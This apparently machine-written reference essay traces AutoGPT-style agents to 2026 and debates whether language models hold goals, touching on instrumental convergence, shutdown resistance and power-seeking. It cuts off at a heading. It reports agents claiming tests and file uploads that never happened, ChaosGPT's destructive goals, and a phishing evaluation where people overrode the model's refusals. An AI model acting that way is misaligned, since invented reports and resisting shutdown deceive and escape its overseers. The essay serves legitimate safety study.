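# From AutoGPT to autonomous coding agents, 2023 to 2026: a test of the claim that language models are not agents

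## The claim that language models are not agents, and why takeoff arguments care

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. An agent, as AI researchers use the word, is a system that chooses actions because of the results it expects from them. In the spring of 2023, programmers tried to turn language models into agents with two open-source programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which gave a model a goal and some tools and let it continue without new instructions. Programmers have continued this work since then, and it led to the autonomous coding agents of 2026.

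The effort to build agents from language models also tests a claim people were making in 2023, that language models are not agents. Writers on AI risk had spent some fifteen years reasoning about machines that pursue goals, and the most capable AI available to the public then did not look like such a machine. ChatGPT answered a question and then did nothing until the next one. Some people concluded that the old worries no longer applied, and others that the systems to worry about had not arrived yet. Both conclusions depend on whether a language model given an objective and the means to act comes to hold lasting goals or only gets better at tasks that people set.

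### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A few hundred rounds produce a page. The model learns to predict tokens through imitation training, which adjusts its network to make its predictions more accurate on an enormous quantity of human writing. Companies usually then train it further, for example to follow instructions or through outcome training, which rewards the model for the result of a whole sequence of actions, such as code that passes its tests.

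A language model can write "I will now delete the file", but deleting the file takes a scaffold, which is ordinary software that carries out the model's commands. Suppose the goal is to find the cheapest train from Leeds to Bristol. The scaffold sends the model a text containing that goal, a list of available commands (search the web, open a page, save a note) and a record of what has happened so far. The model continues the text with a command. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the record and sends the updated text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes that the job is done or the budget runs out. AutoGPT was a loop of this general kind. The model and its scaffold together make a language model agent, and one continuous episode, from instructions to end, is a run.

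By one influential definition, that could be an agent in the sense used in the old arguments. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as anything that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Omohundro adds that how the system is built makes no difference, so neural nets, theorem provers and genetic algorithms all count.

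The 2023 claim that language models are not agents could mean two things. The weaker version is that the network alone is not an agent, which is plausible, though a developer can get around this limitation in an afternoon by adding a scaffold. The much stronger version is that even with a scaffold, the system has only assigned goals, meaning those set by the prompt, the user or a test. A goal of the system's own would be one that nobody assigned and that persists when the prompt changes. People feared this second kind of goal.

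### Why goals matter to a takeoff

Omohundro makes the case with a chess robot whose only goal is to win and which can reason about how its actions affect the future. It can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. More hardware would make it play better, so it has a reason to acquire more. A better algorithm would improve every future game, so rewriting its own software is among the best things it can do. It also has a reason to protect its goal, since a successor that preferred checkers would win fewer chess games. Nobody programmed any of these motives into the robot, but the result, in Omohundro's words, is something like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Omohundro argues that forbidding self-modification wouldn't help much, because a capable system could build a second program to run the improved computations for it.

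Winning is the robot's final goal. Access, hardware and continued operation are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this observation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that several instrumental goals would raise the chances of success for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them whatever their final goals are. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. An agent needs no inner urge to pursue these goals, which is why Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive". He points out that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, though most people find it useful to do so.

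The instrumental convergence thesis has more qualifications than its reputation suggests. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and thinking takes time and effort. Bostrom expects an agent to value self-improvement very highly in one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow goes further in *Instrumental Convergence?*. Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random, and considers whether her choices will promote her survival, her cognitive enhancement, new technology or the acquisition of resources. Gallow argues that none of these deserves better than even odds, although instrumental rationality does bias her choices in some other ways. Real AI systems don't get their goals from a random draw. The claim that "almost any goal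 leads to power-seeking" therefore needs an argument about which goals a system is likely to have.

Fast takeoff is the scenario in which all this becomes urgent: a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days to months, too quick for society to adjust. (Bostrom's own categories, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, are minutes to days for fast, months or years for moderate, and decades or centuries for slow.) The book's model of the process, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* summarise, fits on one line:

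$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort going into improving it, and *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system supplies most of it, and *O* then rises with *I*. If *O* = *cI* and *R* stays constant, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of *R* ln 2 / *c*. This feedback loop can still be slow. If intelligence doubled every ten years, everybody would have plenty of time. Getting from human level to far beyond it in weeks requires a large *c*, a low *R*, or an *R* that drops along the way.

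Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. *Superintelligence 6* is not persuaded, and illustrates why with a calculation about crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, it saves 0.05% of work time, so the next round of improvements arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A project has to supply a large share of its own inputs before this feedback speeds up its progress much. A commenter on the notes questions another of Bostrom's suggestions, that a new human-level AI might leap ahead by quickly reading the internet, and asks why it would have reached human level without already having read most of it. Language models have made this objection more plausible, because their training starts with reading.

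None of this algebra has a term for goals. Engineers could supply *O* with AI tools that do exactly as instructed, and another commenter remarks that the first program good at optimising algorithms could work on its own source code as an abstract exercise, with no interest in the outside world. Goals matter to who decides whether a takeoff starts and continues. A system with lasting goals has reasons to improve itself and gather resources without being asked, and to continue when someone objects, whereas a tool stops when its users do. If language models have no goals, that weakens the case for an AI taking off without being told to, but it does much less to weaken the case for a takeoff that a company runs on purpose.

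### One premise, two lessons

Sceptics use the claim to argue that arguments about goal-seeking AI don't apply to language models. Omohundro's robot resists being switched off because it can't win games while it is off, but a system that only predicts text has no games to win. In their view, people who apply these arguments to GPT-4 are relying on a theory from before 2023 instead of examining the system itself.

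The detour use starts from nearly all the same premises but leads to the opposite outlook. On this view, language models lack goals, so they are not the systems that takeoff arguments concern. Those systems will come later and by other means. Even if language models improve smoothly year after year, that will be weak evidence about takeoff, much as smooth progress in chess engines would be.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, was an early and clear holder of a view of this second kind. Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, expected language models to stall before they could transform the world, and was exasperated by people who thought this settled the matter of risk. One target was the blogger Venkatesh Rao, who had argued at length that a model trained on internet text would not become a powerful agent but that an AI with a robot body might.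 Fine, Byrnes replied, then people will build the one with the body, so let us talk about that one. (Byrnes reaffirmed the post in June 2026, apart from the word "plateau".)

Byrnes thought language models were missing, in part, reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. In the comments, Byrnes describes it as necessary for dangerous levels of capability and as far more central to the brain than to the chatbots of the day, where it served as a finishing step. This makes the view more testable than it first appears, because companies might make reinforcement learning central to language models too, in which case language models would turn out to be on the main path to transformative AI. Byrnes ruled out transformative AI in 2023 and thought it unlikely in 2024, but held that confidence should fall after that, because ten or twenty years is ample time for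 new techniques.

The simplest reply to the claim that language models are not agents is that people will try as hard as they can to turn them into agents, because agents that carry out long-term goals are more useful. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adopts this argument in place of a more elaborate account of how agency might emerge during training.

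### "Simulators": characters with goals, a model without

The most careful version of the claim comes from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, a couple of months before ChatGPT came out. Earlier theorists had sorted imaginable AIs into agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out commands, and oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that language models are simulators, which fit none of these categories. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) explained the argument to a wider audience in *Janus' Simulators*.

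Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern a chess player, the opponent and the rain outside without favouring any of them or sharing the player's goal. In the same way, a model can continue one general's speech, then the opposing general's reply, then a weather report. Janus calls these products simulacra. A simulated general may plan, persuade and adapt well, but lasts only as long as the text includes the general, and the model will write the general's defeat as readily as a victory.

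Janus argues from how imitation training works that a language model has no underlying goal, not even that of predicting well. A model with that goal might steer conversations towards dull, predictable text, or resist being switched off in the middle of a prediction. Training compares each prediction with the next token of a document that already exists. The model's own output never becomes part of what it must predict next, so it cannot influence its task and nothing rewards it for trying. The documents also come from millions of people who wanted incompatible things, so predicting them all accurately gives the model no reason to adopt any one person's aims.

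This is a good argument about models fresh from imitation training, but it is less reassuring than sceptics might like. A simulated burglar can't steal anything while it is only words on a screen. If a scaffold gives it a web browser and a bank login, it can steal real money, even if the model and its character are distinct. The scaffold also keeps the scene going, which removes one reason the characters were so short-lived.

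Outcome training lets the model's output affect what comes next and rewards the model for how things turn out, so the step in janus's argument about missing incentives no longer holds there. Whether goals actually form under such training is an empirical question that "Simulators" cannot settle.

### Ruthenis: almost no data

In December 2023 Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, made the boldest version of the argument that language models are a detour. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) asks readers to drop the word "AI" because it covers two classes of system. The first is whatever current training methods produce. The second, which is the class people fear, consists of systems that model the world, search privately for actions that would achieve their goals, and then take those actions. Its only known members are humans and some human organisations.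 Ruthenis therefore argues that finding that language models do not plot shows that they are outside the second class, but is almost no evidence about AGI, meaning AI with the general abilities of a person.

Ruthenis argues that language models could grow a thousandfold under the training methods of the day without threatening human survival, and that for the same reason they would not invent whole new fields of science on their own. Any change that gave them this ability would, on this view, also make them a threat. Ruthenis fears that a researcher who has correctly concluded that language models are safe will make a small change to the design to get past some obstacle, and go on thinking of the result as just a language model.

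A commenter objected that a language model agent built with a scaffold might become powerful while each single pass through the network stayed too weak to scheme, because it would plan in written steps that people can read. The commenter gave this about a 15% chance for an AI able to automate research. Ruthenis agreed that such a system was conceivable but expected it to need a prohibitive amount of computing power, so that a new architecture would reach that level first. This expectation was "a hunch", based on AutoGPT's repeated failures and on private reasoning that Ruthenis declined to publish. Ruthenis "won't be totally flabbergasted" if a clever scaffold works after all.

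So the argument relied rather little on AutoGPT, which could not have supported much more. Its failures showed that one early scaffold around the models of 2023 did not work well, but not whether it was the wrong kind of system or the right kind and not good enough yet. Another commenter in the same thread had considered the same designs and judged them expensive but affordable for a large project.

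When challenged, Ruthenis also conceded that the title might be overstated and defended a narrower claim, that the limits of what current models compute in a single pass need not be the limits of an AGI. That seems right, but it is much weaker than "nearly no data". Ruthenis also says that a fast takeoff "isn't load-bearing" in this version of the worry, since an AI with the abilities of a human genius would probably be dangerous enough without improving itself. The inference from "these are not the real agents" to "gradual progress tells us little about takeoff" is an extra step, and it depends on the claim that the real agents will be something else.

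The view may be unfalsifiable. If a language model agent behaves well, defenders of the view can say it was never the kind of system they feared. If it schemes, they can say someone changed the design enough to make it that kind. But the view also links these systems' safety to their weakness, and that link can be tested. A descendant of AutoGPT that did long, difficult, original work and still had no goals beyond its instructions would be evidence against Ruthenis's view.

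### Five questions for the evidence

The question "Is it an agent?" is too coarse for three years of very different systems, so this reference sorts the evidence using five questions of its own, listed below. In practice, the answer for a single system can be a clear yes to one question and a clear no to another.

1. *Does the system finish long tasks?* This measures skill. A yes makes trouble for anyone who expected capable agents to need a different kind of AI, but a system can work for days on an assigned goal and have no other.

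2. *Does it return to its goal after obstacles?* A program that halts at the first error message is following a script. One that finds another way round is closer to what Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, means by "wanting", a term for behaviour which leaves open what goes on inside.

3. *Does it carry the goal from one run or setting to another?* Bostrom observed that software agents can copy themselves and switch bodies, so that for them survival may be largely a matter of the goal continuing. A language model agent whose aims vanish when the run ends fails this test, however determined it was ten minutes earlier. Notes that a scaffold saves from one run and pastes into the next complicate the scoring, because then the goal may persist in a text file and nowhere else.

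4. *Does it pursue the goal against its instructions?* Omohundro's robot resists the off switch. Going around a restriction in order to finish an assigned task counts here too, and it can do real damage, but it is compatible with the task being the only goal there is.

5. *Does the goal come from anywhere other than the prompt or the test?* An experimenter who tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and then catches it blocking its own shutdown, may have measured obedience. The evidence for a goal of the system's own is better when nobody suggested the goal, when the setting did not hint at it, and when it turns up again under a prompt about something else.

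## AutoGPT and BabyAGI in 2023: how they worked and why they failed

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, and by the end of the month two people outside the AI laboratories had written programs that ran it in a loop. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, announced his on 28 March, and Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a software company in Edinburgh, released AutoGPT two days later. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up co-founder and thought GPT-4 might be able to run the whole company. A friend named the prototype BabyAGI. Nakajima then realised that it worked better as a general assistant, and he shared a version with only 105 lines of code.

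### BabyAGI: a to-do list with no end

BabyAGI keeps a to-do list and calls the language model for three jobs: doing a task, thinking of new tasks and reordering the list. Each job has its own prompt, with blanks that the program fills in. The user supplies an objective and a first task. Developers of LangChain, a toolkit for linking prompts together, soon wrote their own version, and LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* contains its prompts and code. Each turn has four steps:

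1. The program takes the first task off the list and has the model do it. The prompt contains the objective, the task and the names of up to five earlier tasks.
2. The program saves the model's answer in a vector database, which represents texts as lists of numbers so that software can look up the ones closest in meaning to a query.
3. With a second prompt, the program gives the model the objective, the latest result and the unfinished tasks, and requests new tasks that do not overlap with the old ones.
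4. With a third prompt, it has the model put the list in order, without removing anything.

The guide's example has the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". On the first turn the model wrote a four-item plan, and the other two prompts turned this into a list of five tasks. On the second turn it took up the task of gathering the day's expected temperatures and reported a low of 55 degrees Fahrenheit and a high of 68. It made these numbers up, because it had no access to a forecast. On the third turn it reported clear skies, a current temperature of 65 and a range for the day of 60 to 70. By then the list had grown to nine tasks, two of them about the chance of rain, and the model still hadn't written a weather report. The run ended only because LangChain's developers had set a limit of three turns.

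LangChain accurately says that BabyAGI can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Nakajima's original version did not act on its answers, and other developers later added tools such as web access.

The two temperature ranges conflict because the program looks up earlier results before each task but gives the model only the names of the tasks that produced them. On the third turn, the prompt therefore listed the temperature task as done but left out the temperatures, and the model made up new ones.

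The code also shows why BabyAGI kept running. None of the three prompts asks the model to check whether it has met the objective. The model is asked for new tasks on every turn, and the third prompt tells it not to delete any. Unless the user sets a limit, the loop continues until somebody interrupts it or the money runs out.

### AutoGPT: thought, command, result

AutoGPT had more features. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The project's early README file, *Auto GPT*, describes a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Later in 2023, Significant Gravitas, Richards's company, advertised it as a way to achieve "whatever goal you set". The model could search the web, read and write files, and start more copies of GPT-4 to help. Its short-term memory was the recent part of the record, which had to fit into the context window,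 the maximum amount of text that a model can read at once. For long-term memory, the scaffold used a vector database, from which it fetched passages that seemed relevant.

At each turn the model wrote a thought, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of its own work and a command. The program then waited for the user to approve the command. Users did this by typing "NEXT COMMAND" in the first version and "y" in a later one, where "y -100" approved a hundred steps in advance. A "continuous mode" ran commands without approval. Richards advised against using it, because the agent might run forever or do things its user would not have authorised.

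LangChain's *AutoGPT example finding Winning Marathon Times* records GPT-4 running in LangChain's copy of AutoGPT with the approval step switched off. Its modest goal was to make a table of the winning Boston Marathon times for the five years to 2022, with the winners' names and countries.

The model began with a web search. On the second turn, it wrote that the search had not given it what it needed and that it must switch to reading a web page, but it then ran another web search. On the third turn, it opened Wikipedia's list of winners and found the times. It saved them in a table to a file on the fourth turn and saved the same table to a second file on the fifth. On the sixth, it saved the table to a third file, adding a row noting that the pandemic had cancelled the 2020 race. It displayed the table on both the seventh and eighth turns, and on the ninth it declared the task complete.

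The table is correct for the men's race but leaves out the women's winners. This run shows AutoGPT working well. The model changed its approach after a search failed, which is slight evidence that it could return to its goal after an obstacle. But its next command did not always follow from the plan it had written, and on the fifth and sixth turns its thoughts went back to the point where it had just found the times and did not mention the file it had just written.

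### Excitement, then reviews

Kahn wrote on 15 April, when both programs were less than three weeks old. People were already posting videos of BabyAGI looking for sales leads, and others had used AutoGPT to research products and prepare for podcasts. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that such agents were potentially much more powerful than language models alone, and that it was easy to imagine situations where they would be hard to control. He thought the most immediate risk was a large bill from OpenAI. Stars on the code-sharing site GitHub work like bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. AutoGPT had 161,310 of them by April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

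Avram Piltch, a technology editor, spent a couple of weeks with both programs and could not find one practical use that either did well. His Tom's Hardware review, *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, describes his most successful session, in which AutoGPT built a three-page website for a company he had invented. It took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. Piltch had specified that the company collected no user data, but AutoGPT wrote a privacy policy listing the personal information the company might collect. It also wrote that the company had a team of experienced developers.

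In another session, AutoGPT generated a Windows tutorial and wrote that it would test it on a sample of users. About ten seconds later, it wrote that it had made improvements based on their feedback, but there were no users. While building the website, it had also described successfully transferring files to a web server, though Piltch had given it no login for one.

Piltch asked BabyAGI for five Windows tutorials. After writing the first one on its list, it replaced the list and started again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It kept doing this until he stopped it manually.

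Piltch's main complaint was that neither program asked follow-up questions. A reader objected that AutoGPT accepts typed comments at the approval step, not just "y". The correction is fair, but most of the complaint still holds because the user has to notice the problem. AutoGPT made something up where a human web designer who knew nothing about the client would have called to ask.

### The first measurements

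Researchers soon quantified these impressions. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), one of whom came from the AutoGPT project, tested AutoGPT on *GAIA*, a set of 466 questions that people find easy but tedious, each with a single short answer. One question is how many patients a particular 2018 acne trial enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (the answer is 90). Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 questions roughly five to ten with several tools, and Level 3 questions any number.

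| Who answered | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person chose | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running on GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |

AutoGPT's score at Level 2 works out to one correct answer in 245, worse than the same model scored without tools. It was also slower than people, averaging 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question against their 6.8. GPT-4 did much better when a person picked its plugins, so much of AutoGPT's trouble may have come from choosing tools. Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's prompts and settings contributed to its poor results, and wanted a new evaluation.

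These scores are now out of date. By October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) listed a score of 64.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, using a general-purpose scaffold on the 165 GAIA questions with public answers. The full run cost about $666. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a slightly older model, scored within a percentage point of Opus 4 for $122.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena*, a set of working imitations of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing a store's web pages. They wrote 812 tasks for these sites, such as posting a question about whether one needs a car in New York, and checked the outcome of each task rather than comparing the agent's clicks with a reference sequence. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample, taking an average of 110 seconds per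 task.

Other researchers found the same weakness in other settings. *AgentBench* (2023) compared 27 models in eight environments and identified poor long-term reasoning, decision-making and instruction following as the main obstacles to usable agents. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested AutoGPT-style agents on simulated shopping and household chores. The agents did significantly better when given suggestions from other programs trained by imitation learning.

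The evaluation group METR set the most ambitious tasks. Its paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined how close agents were to surviving on their own by earning money, buying computing power and copying themselves onto new machines. The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave each the same 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to obtain a real student's university login with a phishing email. The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails.

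The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All four found the password, and the other five successes were on three more of the easier tasks: making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up an election result on Wikipedia. The best agent completed four tasks, and no other agent completed more than two. In the phishing run that the paper describes, the agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name as the target, built an unconvincing login page and finally clicked repeatedly on the wrong part of a web host's sign-up form.

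### Where the failures came from

Many of these failures began with lost context. When the record of a run outgrew the context window, one of METR's scaffolds dropped the earliest actions, so an agent could repeat its first attempt because it no longer had a record of it. Context was also lost in delegation, when agents handed subtasks to fresh copies of the model without the account details the copies needed.

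Loops also occur when the whole record fits in the context window, because after three identical failed commands, a fourth can be the most likely continuation of the text. Kinniment and colleagues set their models to always choose the most probable token, which probably made looping worse. For one of their agents, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a loop. They thought small changes to the sampling, training or scaffold might help.

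Invented results come from the same tendency to continue text. In human writing, an instruction to gather temperature data is usually followed by some temperatures, so a model given that instruction may make them up. Neither BabyAGI nor AutoGPT separately checked whether a claimed action had taken place, so the claim entered the record and the agent carried on as if it were true.

Agents were bad at judging when to stop. BabyAGI never stopped, but Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 often gave up too soon, declaring 54.9% of feasible tasks impossible. Much of this came from a line in their instructions telling the agent to stop if it thought a task could not be done. Removing the line raised GPT-4's success on feasible tasks from 8.63% to 13.02%, but GPT-4 then recognised fewer of the impossible tasks.

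Failed runs were also expensive. OpenAI charged about 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens for GPT-4 and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens. The scaffold sent the record back to the model at every step, so an 8,000-token record cost 24 cents per step in input alone. Fifty such steps cost $12, even if they achieved nothing.

The agents also did not improve with practice. Overcoming an obstacle in one run did not change GPT-4's network, so the next run kept nothing from it except any notes the scaffold had saved. Zhou and colleagues had written many of their tasks in sets of near-identical variants, and GPT-4 completed every variant in only four of the 61 sets they analysed for consistency. They suggested adding a memory so that agents could reuse strategies that had worked.

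A long task multiplies all these weaknesses. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is

$$P = p^n$$

At 95% reliability per step, an agent completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077). To complete it half the time, the agent needs about 98.6% reliability per step. With 99% reliability, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, and with 99.9%, a 693-step task.

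The GAIA scores allow a rough check. If Level 2 questions take about twice as many steps as Level 1 questions, the success rate at Level 2 should be the Level 1 rate squared. Squaring gives 9.2% for GPT-4 with plugins, which scored 9.7%, and 2.1% for AutoGPT, which scored 0.4%. The close match for GPT-4 may be luck, because the levels are only loosely defined, but AutoGPT's larger drop is what one would expect if early mistakes make later ones more likely.

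The formula underestimates how often agents succeed when they can notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that goes wrong on 5% of steps but repairs nearly three quarters of its errors does as well as one that is 98.6% reliable per step. METR's agents recovered from some mistakes, especially when an error message explained what was wrong. An agent can go from failing almost every long task to completing half of them if its per-step reliability improves by a few percentage points, so a very low score in 2023 was weak evidence that success was far away.

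### ChaosGPT

In April 2023 an AutoGPT user ran an experiment that the old arguments about AI risk seemed to call for, giving an agent named ChaosGPT five goals: to wipe out the human race, rule the world, spread chaos, manipulate people into obedience and live forever. The agent looked up nuclear weapons and insulted humanity on Twitter, but made no progress on any of its goals.

So writing down a goal did not produce a persistent agent in any interesting sense. The goals lasted because the scaffold put them back in GPT-4's prompt at every turn, and the same model would have pursued different goals if given a different list. ChaosGPT is much weaker evidence about the danger of assigned goals, because AutoGPT was too unreliable to produce even an accurate privacy policy for a three-page website, which is enough to explain why it failed to destroy humanity. A competent agent with the same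 list would be dangerous even if the goals were entirely its user's.

METR ran a similar experiment. It ended the standing prompt for its simplest agent by telling the model that its ultimate goal was "to gain and maintain control of as many resources as possible", and then gave it a specific task. None of the outcomes that Kinniment and colleagues list looks like an agent setting its task aside to acquire resources.

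In the phishing run, the model's training conflicted with its assigned goal. The agent refused to continue ten times, in about 6% of its actions, and each time a person replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". This reluctance is the closest thing in these runs to a disposition that did not come from the prompt and that resisted instructions. But it was a reluctance to do the task rather than a goal, and editing one sentence usually removed it.

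### Unskilled, or without goals?

AutoGPT lost track of its purpose, announced successes that had not happened, and repeated itself. One would expect this from any system with a poor memory and unreliable judgement, whatever its goals. But people who thought that language models were not agents could also take it as support for their view, and say that AutoGPT failed because nothing in it wanted to succeed. By the end of 2023, theorists were arguing about whether long tasks require that kind of wanting.

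Much of GPT-4's tendency to give up in WebArena depended on a single line of its instructions, so it is weak evidence that the model lacked drive. Loops are also ambiguous, since a system might repeat an action because it is persistent or because it cannot generate a better one.

Competence, at least, was already improving. METR tested both an early version of GPT-4 and the released version, which had more training in being helpful. The released version completed a few more tasks, although nobody had trained it specifically for such tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models. Piltch also expected agents to improve as language models did. Within two years, companies were training models directly on the results of the models' own actions.

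One of METR's tasks came close to testing for self-preservation. The researchers told an agent built on Claude to make sure that its scaffold would always restart after a crash or a reboot. Because of how the researchers' tools worked, the real scaffold ran elsewhere, and the agent's machine held a simulated one. The agent wrote a restart script that pointed to the wrong location, then tried to shut the scaffold down to test the script. Had the real scaffold been on that machine, the agent would have ended its own run and been unable to restart. To resist being switched off, as Omohundro's chess robot does, an agent needs some understanding of its own situation. The Claude agent did not know where its scaffold was or how to start it, so its mistake is not evidence of whether it would have minded being off.

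## The dispute of late 2023 over whether long tasks require wanting things

By late 2023, people were asking those who had predicted dangerous AI agents when they would change their minds. GPT-4 was plainly clever but did not seem to want anything. One sceptic on the forum LessWrong called this gap between intelligence and agency surprising and complained that no alignment theorist had predicted it. The sceptic would have trusted the theorists' warnings more if their theories had made good predictions.

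In November, Nate Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that language models' weakness at long tasks and their lack of visible wants were "more-or-less the same fact". He argued that models would also start to look as if they wanted things if they got better at long tasks, so people who had expected agents had nothing to explain yet.

### Soares's argument

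Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whatever happens inside it. Wanting in this sense therefore comes in degrees. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but Soares thinks people might reasonably talk about a blender's goals if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, a joke he borrows from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, since it gets there whatever its opponent plays.

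The argument rests on the fact that plans run into obstacles. Soares's examples of long tasks are a novel engineering project and a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. Over months of engineering, parts fail and assumptions turn out to be wrong. An agent that picks a new target after every setback won't reach its original one, so a successful agent has to notice each obstacle, get around it and return to the same target. This behavior counts as wanting under Soares's definition.

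An AI might avoid this by writing out a complete plan in advance. In an older comment that a reader quoted in the discussion, Soares argued that this was hopeless because the plan would need instructions for every possible surprise. Ten experiments with three possible results each can turn out in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and the plan would have to cover all of them, including how to revise one's theories after each experiment. A reasoner that works as the results come in has to interpret only ten. So people would have to consult an AI that only gives advice at every step, and they would then have to trust it much as they would an agent.

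Soares's second claim, made with "even less argument" by his own account, was that what an AI ends up wanting need not be what its developers trained it for or what its users asked for. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans came to want things like good food, warmth and admiration, and later invented birth control. Soares expected an AI to end up wanting a similar mix of things that had accompanied success in training. If people then tried to shut the AI down, they would be another obstacle for it to get around. Most of the danger depends on this second claim, because an agent that wanted exactly what its user wanted would be a good assistant.

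### Wants that a new prompt can change

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, replied that this was the wrong kind of wanting. A system that is good at working out which action would produce the most X will work just as well on Y if asked about Y instead. It adapts to obstacles in both cases, but whoever writes the prompt decides what it "wants". Arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants, or to discover what it wants through testing. Christiano called the step from one kind of wanting to the other "a sleight of hand".

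The distinction is between redirectable wants, which a new prompt replaces, and lasting wants, which survive a new prompt. The AutoGPT agent that made a table of marathon winners had a weak, redirectable want. ChaosGPT's desire to wipe out humanity was equally redirectable.

Christiano also thought language models already provided some evidence. AIs were managing longer and longer tasks and still showed no lasting wants, which he thought ought to change people's minds a little. The absence of wants would be unsurprising to someone who believed that AIs couldn't do long tasks either. He asked Soares to name a task that no AI could do before it had wants, and suspected that Soares would still be writing such posts after AI had made research ten times faster. He was not impressed by the foreshadowing example, because an author can decide how the story ends and then put in the hints.

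Another commenter answered on Soares's behalf with a challenge Soares had set elsewhere. The challenge was to train a model only on text from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it invents the indirect answers that later theorists came up with. This is a real test, though an expensive one. But it measures original thinking, and a model that passed it might still have no lasting wants.

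Christiano thought lasting wants would come from how models are rewarded in training. He thought a model that earns high reward across many different settings is likely to want reward itself, or something that regularly came with it. He expected this tendency to grow as models became more competent, and he gave long tasks no special role. On his account, each new model is evidence about whether he was right, whether or not it can run a six-month project.

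### Distant goals without a part that wants them

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, pointed out that companies pursue long-term goals through employees who may care only about this week's assignment. A manager keeps redirecting them. A scaffold can do the same for a language model by giving it one small job after another, in which case no part of the network needs to care how the project ends.

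This also answers the argument from the 59,049 histories, since the scaffold can query the model again after each surprise. Greenblatt imagined a six-month project in which a person rates each hour of the AI's work by how promising it seems. Training on those ratings would teach the AI to take actions that look good to the rater, and would be much less likely to make it care about the result in month six. Greenblatt conceded that an AI trained this way might perform worse, but thought it was unclear how much worse.

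Greenblatt gave two reasons for thinking that the language model agents of 2023 had no hidden goals. People had designed, and understood, the prompts and scaffolds that made the agents pursue goals. The agents also wrote their intermediate goals in words that anyone could read. He said this would stop being true if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning. Another commenter expected that to happen, because anyone who trained an agent to pursue goals harder would visibly benefit and others would copy them.

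A network without goals can still be part of a dangerous agent. Another participant compared the network to a calculator, which is a tool by itself but can be part of a larger machine that pursues an objective. In a scenario the participant described but did not think likely, developers would repeatedly let the whole system overcome more obstacles by itself so that it could handle harder tasks. Eventually the system would have dangerous power, even though nobody had trained a network with goals.

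### Kokotajlo's defence

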